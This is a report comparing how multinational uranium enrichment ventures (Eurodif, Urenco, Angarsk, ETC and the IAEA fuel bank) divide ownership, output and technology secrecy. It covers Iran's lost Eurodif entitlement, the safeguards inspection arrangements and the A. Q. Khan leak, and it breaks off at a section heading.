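### Shares in a company without centrifuges

Eurodif's partners owned part of a plant, whereas the centrifuges at Angarsk belonged to a neighbouring Russian state enterprise, the Angarsk Electrolytic Chemical Combine. The centre ordered enrichment from the combine as a customer. The combine had a capacity of about 2.5 million SWU a year, roughly a tenth of Russia's total, according to World Nuclear News' *International enrichment centre agreement signed*.

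Russian planners meant this to be temporary. Ruchkin (2007), in *International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) in Angarsk (Russia)*, explained that the combine first had to become a joint-stock company, which he expected by the end of that year. It could then exchange some of its enrichment capacity for shares in the centre. Later, the shareholders might pay for new cascades of their own.

Neither step had happened by November 2008. Loukianova found that the centre was still buying enrichment from the combine, and that Russia did not intend to install new centrifuges for it. Even Kazakhstan, the centre's first foreign partner, was planning to get enrichment capacity through a separate joint company with Russia on the same site. A later exchange of capacity for shares remains possible, but in its early years the centre was more like a joint buyer of enrichment than a jointly owned plant.

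If France had taken over Tricastin, it would have seized property that belonged partly to foreigners. Russia already owned all the enrichment equipment at Angarsk, so if it had shut its partners out, they would have lost only a contract and the money they had paid for their shares.

### What a 10% partner could block

A partner with 10% can block a decision alone only if the rules require more than 90% of the votes. In ordinary majority votes, Tenex's Banzhaf index is 100% whether it owns 90%, 70% or 51% of the company. It could therefore cut its stake to 51% without giving up any control over ordinary business.

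Small partners would have had more influence over exceptional decisions if the charter set a higher threshold for them. Russian companies commonly need three quarters of the votes to amend their charters. Under that rule, when Tenex held 70%, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine could have blocked a change with their combined 30%, but only if all three voted together. If Tenex had then sold the remaining 19% to one more country, that country could have blocked a change with the support of just one other partner.

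The agreements between governments could also have given a small partner rights that its shares did not. A new member had to sign an agreement similar to the one between Russia and Kazakhstan. In July 2008 Ukraine reportedly sent notes to both Moscow and Astana saying it was ready to join, which suggests that Kazakhstan had some say over new members. Kazakhstan's 10% stake would not have secured this, so any such influence probably came from its position as a founding government.

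These rights gave shareholders no control over the Russian authorities that regulated the trade. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine might have voted down a change to the company's charter, but they had no vote on the necessary import and export licences, which Ruchkin counted on the Russian government to supply. The National Academies list national control over the uranium among the principles Russia set for the centre, along with a promise of export rules that would guarantee shipment to members.

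### The IAEA as observer

Putin proposed that the international centres operate under the "control" of the IAEA. The National Academies point out that the Russian word *kontrol'* often means monitoring, and that Russia had never proposed that the agency manage the plant. At Angarsk, representatives of the shareholder states governed the company, and the IAEA had observer status.

Ruchkin expected the agency to apply safeguards, help the centre gain international recognition and check the non-proliferation records of countries that wanted to join. It might also trigger emergency deliveries if the centre became a back-up supplier. The agency later gained authority over the fuel reserve on the site, but not over the centre itself, where it was an observer with no vote on prices, customers or ordinary deliveries.

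Russia put the combine on its list of plants open to the IAEA, but in November 2008 Russia and the agency had still not agreed on safeguards for the centre, and it was unclear who would pay for them. Russia already had nuclear weapons and hardly needed Angarsk to make more, so the main risk for its partners was that their fuel would not arrive. Inspectors could do little about that risk because they could not make Russia send the uranium.

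## Who is entitled to the output, and how Iran lost its share from Eurodif

Iran paid for a tenth of Eurodif and never received any enriched uranium from it. Iran has since cited this as a reason for enriching at home, while France answers that Iran cancelled the order itself. Judging between them requires knowing what a partner had to do in return for its share of the output, and those obligations differed considerably between Eurodif, Urenco and Angarsk.

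### Three ways to divide the output

At Eurodif, a partner's share of the capital determined its share of the output. Genton calculated in 1980 that France, with 51.53% of the capital, could take about 5.6 million of the plant's 10.8 million SWU a year. The French term for this right, *enlèvement* (removal), also covered a duty to take the output, and Genton wrote that Iran was contractually obliged to take its enrichment. A partner sent natural uranium to the plant, paid for enrichment and collected the enriched uranium some months later. Iran was due to send its first natural uranium in June 1980 and receive its first enriched uranium in January 1981.

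The duty to buy made the plant easier to finance. According to the Belgian Senate's papers, the project needed 23 billion francs up to the end of 1981. Share capital covered 1 billion of this, and loans more than 14 billion. Eurodif had already sold nearly all its output up to 1990, about 90% of it to companies in the shareholders' countries, and expected the income to repay almost all its debts by then.

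Governments also carried some of the lenders' risk. The 1980 convention, reproduced in the Italian Senate's *Adesione alla Convenzione relativa alla Società EURODIF* (1982), required each government to guarantee part of the company's further borrowing in proportion to its country's shareholding, up to a total of 4.3 billion francs. If a country's shareholder left, its government remained liable unless the new shareholder's government took over the guarantee.

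A Urenco partner has no fixed share of the output and no duty to buy. The joint companies must use their "best endeavours" to meet orders from its territory, even if this means building new capacity. Under Article III of the Treaty of Almelo (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971), they must meet the order if the customer's government, or companies in its territory, supply whatever part of the extra money the joint companies and the other governments will not.

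A Urenco partner cannot use its export veto to cut off another partner's fuel, because the veto covers only deliveries outside the three countries. It could still obstruct a new plant by refusing the site. According to Hansard (1980), Urenco produced about 390,000 SWU in 1979 and had so far delivered only to utilities in the partner countries, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands.

The Angarsk centre had no plant of its own in its early years, so it had no output to divide. A partner's entitlement came from the service contract it signed.

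| | Eurodif | Urenco | Angarsk centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much a partner can claim | A percentage of output equal to its shareholding | Whatever its utilities order | Whatever its contract specifies |
| Duty to buy | Yes, for years ahead | Only what its utilities have ordered | Only what it has contracted for |
| If it needs more | It must acquire more shares or find another seller | The companies must try to supply it, and have no choice if the finance is complete | It needs another contract |
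| If it needs less | It still owes payment until someone takes over its share | Its utilities order less, and all the owners bear the loss | It signs a smaller contract next time |

### Italy's surplus

Italy's original 25% share of Eurodif came to 2.7 million SWU a year. Genton estimated that the whole plant could supply about a hundred 900-megawatt reactors, so Italy's share was enough for about 25. In 1982 the Italian government told parliament that this was far more than its reduced reactor programme needed.

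Italy could not reduce its orders unilaterally. After long negotiations, France agreed in March 1980 to take over 8.75 percentage points of Italy's share, or about 945,000 SWU a year, on condition that Italy joined the convention and guaranteed its part of Eurodif's loans from the European Investment Bank. Italy was slow to join, so the state energy group ENI gave the bank a guarantee in the government's place.

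Italy's remaining 16.25% still provided enough enrichment for about 16 reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, Italy decided in July 1990 to close its last two. A partner with no reactors has to find another buyer for its enrichment or pay for a service it cannot use. Italy had been fortunate in 1980 that France wanted a larger share.

### Iran's loan and its tenth of the output

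Iran's entitlement rested on several agreements, which the Paris Court of Appeal (1986) set out. France and Iran signed a general agreement on nuclear cooperation in June 1974. On 23 February 1975 the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) and the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran agreed to create Sofidif, the holding company for Iran's indirect stake in Eurodif, and to divide Sofidif's uranium in proportion to their shareholdings. That November Eurodif reserved 25% of its production for Sofidif, and a protocol signed the same day split this quantity between the French and Iranian shareholders.

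With 40% of Sofidif, Iran could claim 10% of Eurodif's output. At full capacity, its share was 1.08 million SWU a year, or about 284 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3%. That was enough for about ten 900-megawatt reactors, but Iran had only four under construction at the start of 1979.

Iran also agreed on 23 February 1975 to lend the CEA $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed the repayment. Many accounts date the loan to 1974, the year of the general agreement. The loan was worth roughly 4.3 billion francs at the time, nearly a fifth of what the project would need up to 1981. Iran's 10% of Eurodif's share capital came to only 100 million francs.

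In July 1977 Iran lent Eurodif itself another 943 million francs. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that Iran paid $180 million that year for future enrichment, which is probably the same money.

Iran's right to buy uranium came from its shares in Sofidif. Arms Control Today also describes the right as part of the billion-dollar loan, but the loan was a separate contract with its own terms and arbitration clause. Although the loan and the uranium were surely part of one political bargain, France could repay the loan in full without owing Iran any uranium, and Iran could give up the uranium and still demand its money back.

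### The cancellation

Iran's revolutionary government did not want the shah's nuclear programme. In April 1979 it cancelled two reactors that the French company Framatome had just begun to build at Darkhovin, near the Iraqi border. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* notes that their components stayed in France and went into two reactors at Gravelines.

By then Iran had also stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it would need. It had suspended its payments as both a customer and a shareholder, according to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a judgment of the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court. In June Iran told Eurodif that it would not honour its purchase commitments, and it confirmed the cancellation by telex on 23 July. Eurodif's first delivery to Iran was still almost eighteen months away, so the company had not missed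 any deliveries.

Iran did not clearly give up its shares. Genton noted that Iran had made contradictory statements about whether to keep them. According to the Belgian Senate, by the end of 1980 Iran was offering to meet its financial obligations as a shareholder but asking to be released from its duty to buy enrichment. Italy obtained partial relief from the same duty that year, but it gave up shares in return and had a partner willing to take its place. Iran wanted to keep its shares and leave Eurodif to find another buyer for the enrichment.

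### Rival claims and a frozen debt

Eurodif estimated that Iran's default would cost it more than 9 billion francs between 1981 and 1990. This estimate may have been high, since the Belgian papers cite Eurodif's own studies, which found that the plant could produce much less and stay profitable. Iran wanted its billion dollars back with interest.

The Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986) put the French claims at $14 billion, with $9 billion for the uranium and $5 billion for the reactors. These amounts were probably in francs, because the uranium figure matches Eurodif's estimate in francs and arbitrators later awarded about 4 billion francs for the reactors.

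In October 1979 Eurodif and Sofidif obtained a conservatory attachment, a court order that froze the money the CEA and the French state owed Iran while the companies' claim against Iran was pending. The CEA controlled Sofidif, so it was both a debtor to Iran and the controlling shareholder of a company that had asked the court to block repayment. Iran also held a stake in Sofidif, but this did not prevent the claim.

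French courts then considered whether the money could stay frozen, while arbitrators acting under International Chamber of Commerce rules considered whether Iran owed compensation.

| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Paris commercial court | Freezes the repayments, up to 9 billion francs |
| April 1982 | Paris Court of Appeal | Lifts the freeze |
| March 1984 | Court of Cassation | Overturns the 1982 ruling and sends the case to Versailles |
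| April 1985 | Arbitrators | Find that Iranian bodies owe Sofidif compensation, but set no amount |
| July 1986 | Versailles Court of Appeal | Keeps the freeze |
| December 1986 | Paris Court of Appeal | Annuls the arbitrators' award |
| March 1989 | Court of Cassation | Rejects Iran's appeals, so the freeze stands |

The freeze depended on how far state immunity protects a foreign government's assets from seizure. In 1982 the Paris judges reasoned that the money was immune because, once repaid, it would be ordinary public funds of the Iranian state. The Court of Cassation looked instead at what Iran had lent the money for. Iran could lose its immunity if the loan was for a commercial project and the French companies' claim arose from the same project. The Versailles court found that both conditions were met.

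On this reasoning, a partner that lends money to a shared plant also gives the plant security for any claim the plant has against that partner. Iran's loan weakened its position because the money was already in France, although a large lender can normally expect some influence over its borrower.

The arbitration failed over procedure. The parties had told the arbitrators to decide first which disputes they had the power to hear, but the arbitrators ruled on that and the merits together. The contracts had different parties and arbitration clauses, with the seat in Paris under one and in Geneva under others, and no single agreement bound everyone. The Paris Court of Appeal annulled the award because the arbitrators had exceeded their mandate, and it did not decide whether Iran had been entitled to cancel. This ruling and the one in 1982 both went against French companies, so the courts were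 not simply doing what the French side wanted.

### The 1991 settlement

The two governments started to settle while the money was still frozen. *Solutions in Sight for Iranian Funds in France, US* (1986), a report in the Middle Eastern energy newsletter MEES, described an agreement between the foreign ministers under which France would release a first $330 million. Iran's parliament ratified it the following May and so agreed to send the loan dispute to international arbitration, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*. The captors of French hostages in Lebanon had included repayment in their demands, but both governments denied any connection. France had repaid $630 million by September 1989, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989).

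Arbitrators also ruled on disputes over the reactors. MEES's *Arbitrators Order Framatome to Pay Iran FF550mn* (1991) reports an award to Iran for money it had advanced and for contract obligations Framatome had not met. Eight months later, a tribunal in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two other French companies 4.06 billion francs, about $716 million, for the cancelled order, according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991).

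The final settlement came at the end of 1991. According to Arms Control Today, Iran received $1.6 billion for the 1974 loan and interest, which presumably included the earlier instalments. French firms received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurance company. Interest of $600 million over almost seventeen years is about 3% a year, or somewhat more allowing for the instalments. Lending rates were mostly much higher then, so Iran got its capital back but made little on it. It also remained a shareholder in Sofidif.

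### Iran asks for the uranium

By the time of the settlement, Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power, and it demanded enriched uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. In 2007 the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no right to take enriched uranium and no access to the technology.

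The expiry date is credible because Genton reported in 1980, long before France had any reason to make up a date, that Eurodif's claim for lost sales ran to 1990. Iran's best legal argument was that the 1975 agreement tied its right to uranium to its shares in Sofidif, which it still owned, so the right did not end with one supply contract. Whether that argument still held after the settlement depends on the wording of the 1991 agreements, which the ministry summarised but did not quote.

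For the years up to 1990, the French account fits the record better. Iran stopped paying before any uranium was due, said in writing that it did not want any, and spent a decade trying to get its loan back. Nobody can know whether France would have delivered in 1981 if Iran had kept paying. The case is therefore weak evidence that a host will cut off a partner that keeps to its contracts.

Iran's account is stronger for the period after the settlement. Eurodif had long sold enrichment to customers in Japan, West Germany and Switzerland who owned no shares. If the expired contract had been the only obstacle, France could have offered Iran a new one. Western countries already had sanctions on Iran, but the UN did not impose any on its nuclear programme until December 2006, so not offering a new contract was a political choice. France had some reason for caution, because Iran had no working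 power reactor that could use the fuel.

The contracts entitled Iran to repayment of its loan and to a tenth of the output for as long as it paid and the agreement ran. Because the plant and the money were both in France, the French side could sell the uranium elsewhere, hold back the repayments for years and then decline to renew the supply. Iran had no Eurodif property to hold in return, and after 1979 it had no further payments to withhold. France could therefore deny Iran uranium from 1991 without seizing anything, and quite possibly without breaking a contract.

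### What became of the stake

Iran's remaining shares entitled it to part of the profits, but in 2007 it could not collect those either. The UN Security Council had frozen the funds of the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran, which held Iran's 40% of Sofidif, and the French government refused to authorise the transfer of its dividend. A journalist questioning the ministry put the 2006 dividends at 17 to 18 million euros, which the ministry neither confirmed nor denied. The 1980 convention gave Eurodif's foreign public shareholders the right to transfer their dividends to their own countries, but Iran had not signed it.

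Eurodif's plant stopped production in May 2012, and a decree of February 2020 ordered its decommissioning, according to the French nuclear safety authority ASNR. A centrifuge plant replaced it at Tricastin. The *Annual Activity Report 2025* of Orano, the French state-controlled nuclear company, shows that an Orano subsidiary holds 95% of the new plant's parent company. That leaves at most 5% for other shareholders, so Iran, which indirectly held a tenth of the old plant, apparently does not hold a tenth of the new one.

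The same report still lists Sofidif among Orano's companies. The UN and the EU lifted or suspended their nuclear sanctions on Iran under a 2015 agreement but restored them in September 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU Reintroduces Sanctions Against Iran Following UN Snapback* (2025). Any money that Sofidif still owes its Iranian shareholder is probably frozen again.

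## Keeping the technology secret from partners

France kept Eurodif's technology from Italy, Belgium and Spain as well as from Iran. A government that develops enrichment machinery wants as few people as possible to know how to build it, even when it needs partners to pay for a plant.

Governments have handled secrecy between partners in three ways. Urenco's founders share their centrifuge designs under common security rules. France at Eurodif and Russia at Angarsk kept their designs to themselves and let partners buy the output. Under black-box supply, a specialist company delivers finished centrifuges to a plant abroad.

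### Common secrecy rules at Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their existing knowledge of centrifuges. Their treaty, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), required each government to give the joint companies a free licence to its existing centrifuge patents and know-how. The companies would own the results of their joint research. A group with one member from each country was to judge how much each country's earlier work had contributed to the first joint plant design, and the companies would pay royalties accordingly. A country with a weaker design would therefore earn less but keep its access to the others' work.

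Article V and Annex II set the security rules. The three governments follow a common policy on what to classify, and each has an agency that enforces it at home. Each must protect shared secrets at least as strictly as its own secrets of the same grade, and must always meet an agreed minimum standard. If West Germany sent Britain a document marked *Geheim*, Britain would also mark it "Secret" and could not lower that grading without German consent. Documents travel by diplomatic bag or another agreed secure route. A Dutch engineer entering a restricted area at Capenhurst needs Dutch clearance, which the Dutch agency must confirm to the British one in writing beforehand.

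Under Article IV, a government may use what it receives from its partners only for the partnership's work. Passing any of it outside the three countries requires a unanimous vote of the Joint Committee.

Enforcement is much less collective. The committee can demand reports from the national agencies, but the annex gives it no security inspectors. If a secret leaks, the country where the leak happened decides whether anyone has broken the law and whether to prosecute. The other two may offer evidence and must be told the outcome. Each government therefore depends on the other two's security but cannot check it itself.

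### Selling the output and keeping the design

France could keep Eurodif's membranes secret because its partners could check that they were getting what they had paid for by weighing a cylinder of uranium and measuring its enrichment. Secrecy was even easier for Russia at Angarsk, where the shareholders did not own the machines or the drawings.

This kind of secrecy protects only the technology that the holder controls. Iran learned nothing useful about enrichment from its stake in Eurodif, but it later bought drawings and parts for centrifuges, a better technology than the French one, from Khan's network. *Dangerous Liaisons*, an article in the Sierra Club's magazine, describes Iran's enrichment plant as based on Urenco blueprints. Those designs had leaked from a partnership to which Iran never belonged.

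### Black-box supply in New Mexico

The United States had worked on its own centrifuges, but the company that proposed a commercial plant there in the late 1980s wanted to use Urenco's. The European governments released their technology in stages. An agreement of April 1990 let Urenco hand over only the secrets needed to obtain American licences and prepare for construction (Tractatenblad, *Overeenkomst inzake de beveiliging van gegevens betreffende het gas-ultracentrifugeprocédé*, 1990). The agreement was for one year, and the governments extended it in 1991.

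The Treaty of Washington followed in July 1992 and allowed the transfer of technology to build and run a plant. It took effect on 1 February 1995, according to the UK Government (2018). Germany's official law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the English and German texts in *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994).

The centrifuges come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and makes them in Europe. Secret information sent to the United States goes first to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the licensing authority. The NRC gives it a US classification and must protect it at least as well as the Europeans did. It cannot lower the classification without their consent.

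Louisiana Energy Services, which now trades as Urenco USA, runs the plant at Eunice. *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*, an NRC page, records that the American power companies Exelon, Duke Power and Entergy were once partners but left after the company received its licence. Urenco then owned the whole company.

Urenco USA's *Semi-Annual Safety Analysis Report (SAR) Update* (2025) sets out who does what on the site. The construction manager hires contractors and answers to a technology division of the Urenco group in Europe. The American operating company tests, starts up, runs and maintains the plant. Its security manager protects secret material and obtains clearances for the staff.

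Lea County issued bonds to finance the project and holds legal title to the land, buildings and equipment. It leases them to the operating company, which will buy them when the bonds expire after 30 years. Until then, the county has no right to study the equipment. It may not run the plant, and it may not take possession of it even to enforce the lease.

The treaty treats the information built into a centrifuge as classified. Opening a machine is therefore legally much the same as reading a secret drawing, and it requires authorisation from the NRC or one of the three European agencies. American officials still have some access, because the NRC needs some secret information to license and protect the plant. But the American government may not use that information for any other purpose, commercial or otherwise, unless all three European governments agree in writing. The technology may leave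 the United States only to return to one of them.

The treaty also limits the plant to peaceful uses. The same limit covers the uranium it enriches and any plutonium that a reactor makes from that uranium, so the United States cannot avoid the limit by moving the fuel elsewhere.

The plant has grown large under these terms. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Urenco USA is halfway through its planned expansion* (2026) puts the plant's capacity at 4.65 million SWU a year after the fourth new group of centrifuges started up on 30 March. Nuclear News' *Urenco to add 2.1 million SWU of enrichment capacity at its New Mexico plant* (2026) reports that Urenco announced plans in June to add another 2.1 million SWU a year, in up to 24 such groups. With that and some smaller additions, the plant's capacity would reach about 7.1 million SWU a year.

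### France buys half the manufacturer

France needed centrifuges to replace Eurodif's diffusion plant, and its nuclear company, Areva (now Orano), chose Urenco's. France had kept its diffusion membranes secret from its Eurodif partners for decades. To get the centrifuges, it had to accept other countries' secrecy rules, but it negotiated much better terms than it had offered those partners.

Urenco put its centrifuge research and manufacturing into ETC, and Areva took half of the company. Urenco and Areva still competed to sell enrichment, but both bought their centrifuges from ETC. The Treaty of Cardiff, signed in July 2005 and printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), put ETC under a committee of the British, Dutch, German and French governments. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. The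 committee must consent before centrifuge technology leaves the four countries, control of ETC changes or ETC chooses a site for a factory.

Under the treaty, Urenco cannot lawfully use its half-share in ETC to deny France centrifuges or slow down the French plant. Urenco and Areva each certify how many centrifuges they need, and nothing in the treaty may hinder their right to receive them. The governments must also ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries.

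That plant is Georges Besse II, the Orano-controlled successor to Eurodif's plant at Tricastin. ETC makes its centrifuges. The treaty has no rule about who installs or maintains them, so the companies can settle that by contract. France must keep the plant under IAEA safeguards and ensure that it does not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 7.5 million SWU a year, which Orano plans to raise to 10 million, with new production starting in 2028.

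Owning half of ETC does not entitle Orano to see the centrifuge designs. Each government must ensure that owning shares, directly or indirectly, gives no one access to classified information. A French engineer can see this information only with a French security clearance and a need to know it for the job. If an operator learns something new about the centrifuges, the governments must, when necessary, help that knowledge reach ETC. Both of ETC's customers can then benefit from better machines, but expertise in building them accumulates at ETC.

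| | Urenco's three founders | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the centrifuges | ETC | ETC | ETC |
| Who controls the plant | Urenco | Orano | Urenco |
| Government's vote on passing the technology to others | One each | One | None |
| Who may see secret designs | Cleared people with a need to know | Cleared people with a need to know | People cleared by the NRC or a European agency |
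| Treaty protection against ETC refusing machines | Yes, for Urenco | Yes, for Orano | None of its own |

Neither the Treaty of Cardiff nor the later Treaty of Paris contains the term "black box". The French arrangement is looser than the term suggests, since France helps govern the manufacturer and some French citizens may learn its secrets. The American arrangement is closer to a black box, although it too lets regulators see what they need.

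### American secrets from European machines

The Treaty of Paris, signed in February 2011, covers any further plants that Urenco or Areva might build in the United States with ETC's centrifuges. The Eunice plant stays under the Treaty of Washington. Orano now plans a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a capacity of 7.4 million SWU a year. The Treaty of Paris would cover that plant if it used ETC's centrifuges.

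The Europeans had to protect their designs from the Americans, but American law also restricted what the Europeans could learn. Even data from a European centrifuge running in the United States can count as Restricted Data, an American category of nuclear secrets. The annex to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012) therefore sets up a procedure for sending such data to Europe.

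For each plant, the Europeans write a guide to the secret data they expect the machines to produce, covering normal performance, extreme values and faults they have already seen elsewhere. The American government has to accept the guide. An American citizen working at the plant checks new data against it before anyone sends them to Europe. Data within the expected range can be sent because they reveal nothing new. Other data stay in the United States while officials assess them. The Europeans can try to show that they already know what those data would reveal, but they have to do so without seeing them. The NRC also audits a random sample, usually once a year.

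If the data turn out to be new, the United States withholds them unless the governments conclude a separate nuclear cooperation agreement. The procedure also divides ETC's staff by nationality. French employees of ETC are not allowed to see data that are familiar to Urenco but new to Areva.

The negotiators considered new data a remote possibility. They also accepted that the check would be imperfect, because European technicians might be working at the plant when the data appeared. The elaborate procedure still shows how hard it is to keep secrets in a sealed machine once people have to run it, because the machine's behaviour reveals something about its design. Both the supplier and the host may want to control that information.

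### Inspection without design secrets

International inspectors pose a similar problem. The IAEA recruits its staff from many countries, most of which do not have centrifuges, so an inspector who studied the machines closely could take the secret home. But if inspectors never entered the rooms where the centrifuges run, an operator could make weapons-grade uranium there undetected.

Six countries with centrifuge programmes (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) worked on how to inspect enrichment plants without revealing the technology in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983. The IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, also took part. They agreed that inspectors would do most of their checking outside the centrifuge halls, by weighing and sampling the cylinders in which uranium enters and leaves the plant.

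Let F, P and W again be the masses of uranium in the feed, product and waste, with x as the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Leaving aside uranium still inside the plant and errors of measurement, an honest operator's accounts must satisfy two equations:

F = P + W

F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

Suppose a plant takes in 11,750 kg of natural uranium with 0.7% uranium-235. It should deliver 1,000 kg of reactor fuel at 5% and leave 10,750 kg of waste at 0.3%. The natural uranium contains 82.25 kg of uranium-235, of which 50 kg ends up in the fuel and 32.25 kg in the waste. If inspectors found only 950 kg of fuel, they could tell that 50 kg of uranium was missing, including 2.5 kg of uranium-235, without knowing anything about the centrifuges.

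The accounts would still balance, however, if the operator secretly brought in extra uranium, enriched it and removed all of it. The project therefore also gave inspectors "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the centrifuge halls. They may ask to enter without notice, and the operator must admit them within two hours. At a plant of up to 1 million SWU a year, they can do this four to twelve times a year. They follow an agreed route and look for changes such as unexpected pipework or extra points for adding and removing uranium. The operator can use the two hours to cover sensitive equipment, but would struggle to rebuild the pipework in that time.

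This compromise leaves a gap. A visual check might miss the method Wood and colleagues described, sending the product through the same centrifuges again, because it doesn't require new pipes. Since the 1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces and tested the dust for particles of highly enriched uranium, which are much harder to hide. But laboratory results take time and could arrive too late.

The United States and the four European governments reaffirmed their support for the project's conclusions in a minute attached to the Treaty of Paris, printed in Tractatenblad's *Vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van installaties voor de verrijking van uranium* (2011). Yet inspection is less certain in the United States than in Europe. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States keeps a list of civil plants that the IAEA may, but need not, inspect. The Treaty of Washington requires the United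 States to list Eunice, and the parties promise their best efforts to secure safeguards there equivalent to those at Urenco's European plants.

### How Khan got the designs

In 1972 Khan joined FDO, a private engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that did centrifuge work as a subcontractor for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco. FDO was outside the partnership, so Khan never worked for Urenco directly. The Dutch authorities handled his clearance.

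That clearance covered only less sensitive work, but nobody enforced the limit. Khan soon visited the Almelo plant, and in the autumn of 1974 he spent more than two weeks in a restricted part of it, translating secret German documents about a newer centrifuge. A colleague at FDO became suspicious and warned his superiors, with little effect. In October 1975 Khan's employer moved him away from centrifuge work. By then the Dutch security service was also watching him. After leaving for Pakistan, he wrote to former colleagues asking for more information.

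Annex II of the Almelo treaty required the Dutch to act without delay if there was "reasonable suspicion" that secrets had leaked. They had to inform the country the secrets came from, or the Joint Committee if the secrets came from joint work. The Dutch had grounds for suspicion by October 1975 at the latest, but they didn't tell the committee until more than three and a half years later. Meanwhile, Pakistan was buying centrifuge parts from European companies. An earlier report would have given the British and West German governments a reason to look more closely at those sales.

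The partners also had to leave the prosecution to the Netherlands. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of attempting to obtain secret information through his letters. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not properly received the summons. Public Citizen's *Urenco Limited* (2004), a hostile profile by an American campaign group, notes that critics cited Urenco's lax security as a factor in the spread of nuclear technology to Pakistan. The more specific failure was that the partners had common rules but relied on one government to report lapses that would embarrass it.

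The Treaty of Cardiff tightened several of these rules. People from outside the four countries need the committee's agreement to see information graded Confidential or higher, whereas the Almelo annex had no rule about nationality. The new treaty also explicitly limits access to people who need to know. After a leak, the national agency must tell the committee and all the other agencies, and must later report what it found and how it will prevent another leak. Neither treaty has a specific rule for subcontractors, and the country where a leak happens still makes the first report.

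The United States gets less information because the Treaty of Paris requires the Europeans to tell it about a leak outside its territory only if the lost information originated in the United States. The American government could therefore be guarding a design without knowing that someone had already stolen it in Europe.

### Equality and exposure

A purely Dutch programme would probably have leaked too. It would have had the same security service and subcontractor, and Pakistan's first centrifuges followed a Dutch design. Germany had its own leak in the late 1980s, when former employees of the German contractor MAN Technologie, who did not need a foreign partner to get German secrets, helped Iraq with centrifuges.

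Pooling did make the Dutch leak more valuable, because it put German documents within Khan's reach, and Pakistan's later centrifuges followed a German design. A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that three countries each have one design, and that each has an independent 5% chance of a leak over ten years. The figure is only for illustration. The chance of at least one leak is the same whether or not they share:

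1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If three countries each have a 5% chance of a leak and keep their designs separate, each leak exposes one design, and the expected loss is 3 × 5%, or 0.15 designs. If all three countries hold all three designs, any leak can expose all of them. The chance of at least one leak is 14.3%, so the expected loss is 3 × 14.3%, or about 0.43 designs, nearly three times as much. The harm probably increases by less than that, because a state that wants a bomb needs only one workable design.

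Sharing the technology also makes at least one leak more likely than if a single partner held it, raising the chance from 5% to 14% in this example. Urenco's founders accepted that risk so that they could be equals, each able to judge technical proposals for itself. France reduced the risk at Eurodif by keeping its membrane technology to itself, but its partners had to depend on its technical advice.

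France's terms at ETC reduce this dependence without giving every shareholder the centrifuge drawings. France has a protected supply of centrifuges, owns half of ETC and can veto transfers of the technology. But it could not easily replace ETC if the company failed or fell behind, because it has agreed not to support commercial centrifuge research elsewhere unless ETC has first turned the project down.

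Black-box supply also depends on the host leaving the machines closed. There are thousands of centrifuges in France and the United States, and either government could physically seize one and take it apart. Neither has much reason to, since both already have nuclear weapons and had developed their own enrichment technology. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a host would behave if it wanted a bomb and did not yet know how to enrich uranium.

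## The fuel bank owned by the IAEA

A fuel bank stores enriched uranium but has no centrifuges, so its owner has no secret designs to protect from the host. The IAEA has run one in eastern Kazakhstan since 2019, with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

### A private offer and two votes

The investor Warren Buffett provided the $50 million that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) offered in 2006, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel supply until 2012. The offer required a further $100 million, towards which the United States pledged $49.5 million. According to NTI, later pledges came from Norway ($5 million) and the United Arab Emirates ($10 million) in 2008, the European Union (about $32 million) in December 2008, and Kuwait ($10 million) in March 2009. Kazakhstan eventually gave $400,000 as well as the site, according to Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA.

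NTI's other condition, approval by the IAEA's 35-member board within two years, was harder to meet, and NTI extended the deadline three times. The board usually decides by consensus, but in November 2009 Russia asked for a vote on its own fuel reserve at Angarsk (Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*). Russia won 23 to 8, with three abstentions. The opponents, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, feared for their right to enrich uranium.

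On 3 December 2010 the board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, reports several reasons for the change. The United States lobbied hard, members had more time to consider the plan, and some of the strongest opponents had left the board. The plan also stated that a country could buy from the bank without giving up enrichment.

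### Buying and paying for 90 tonnes

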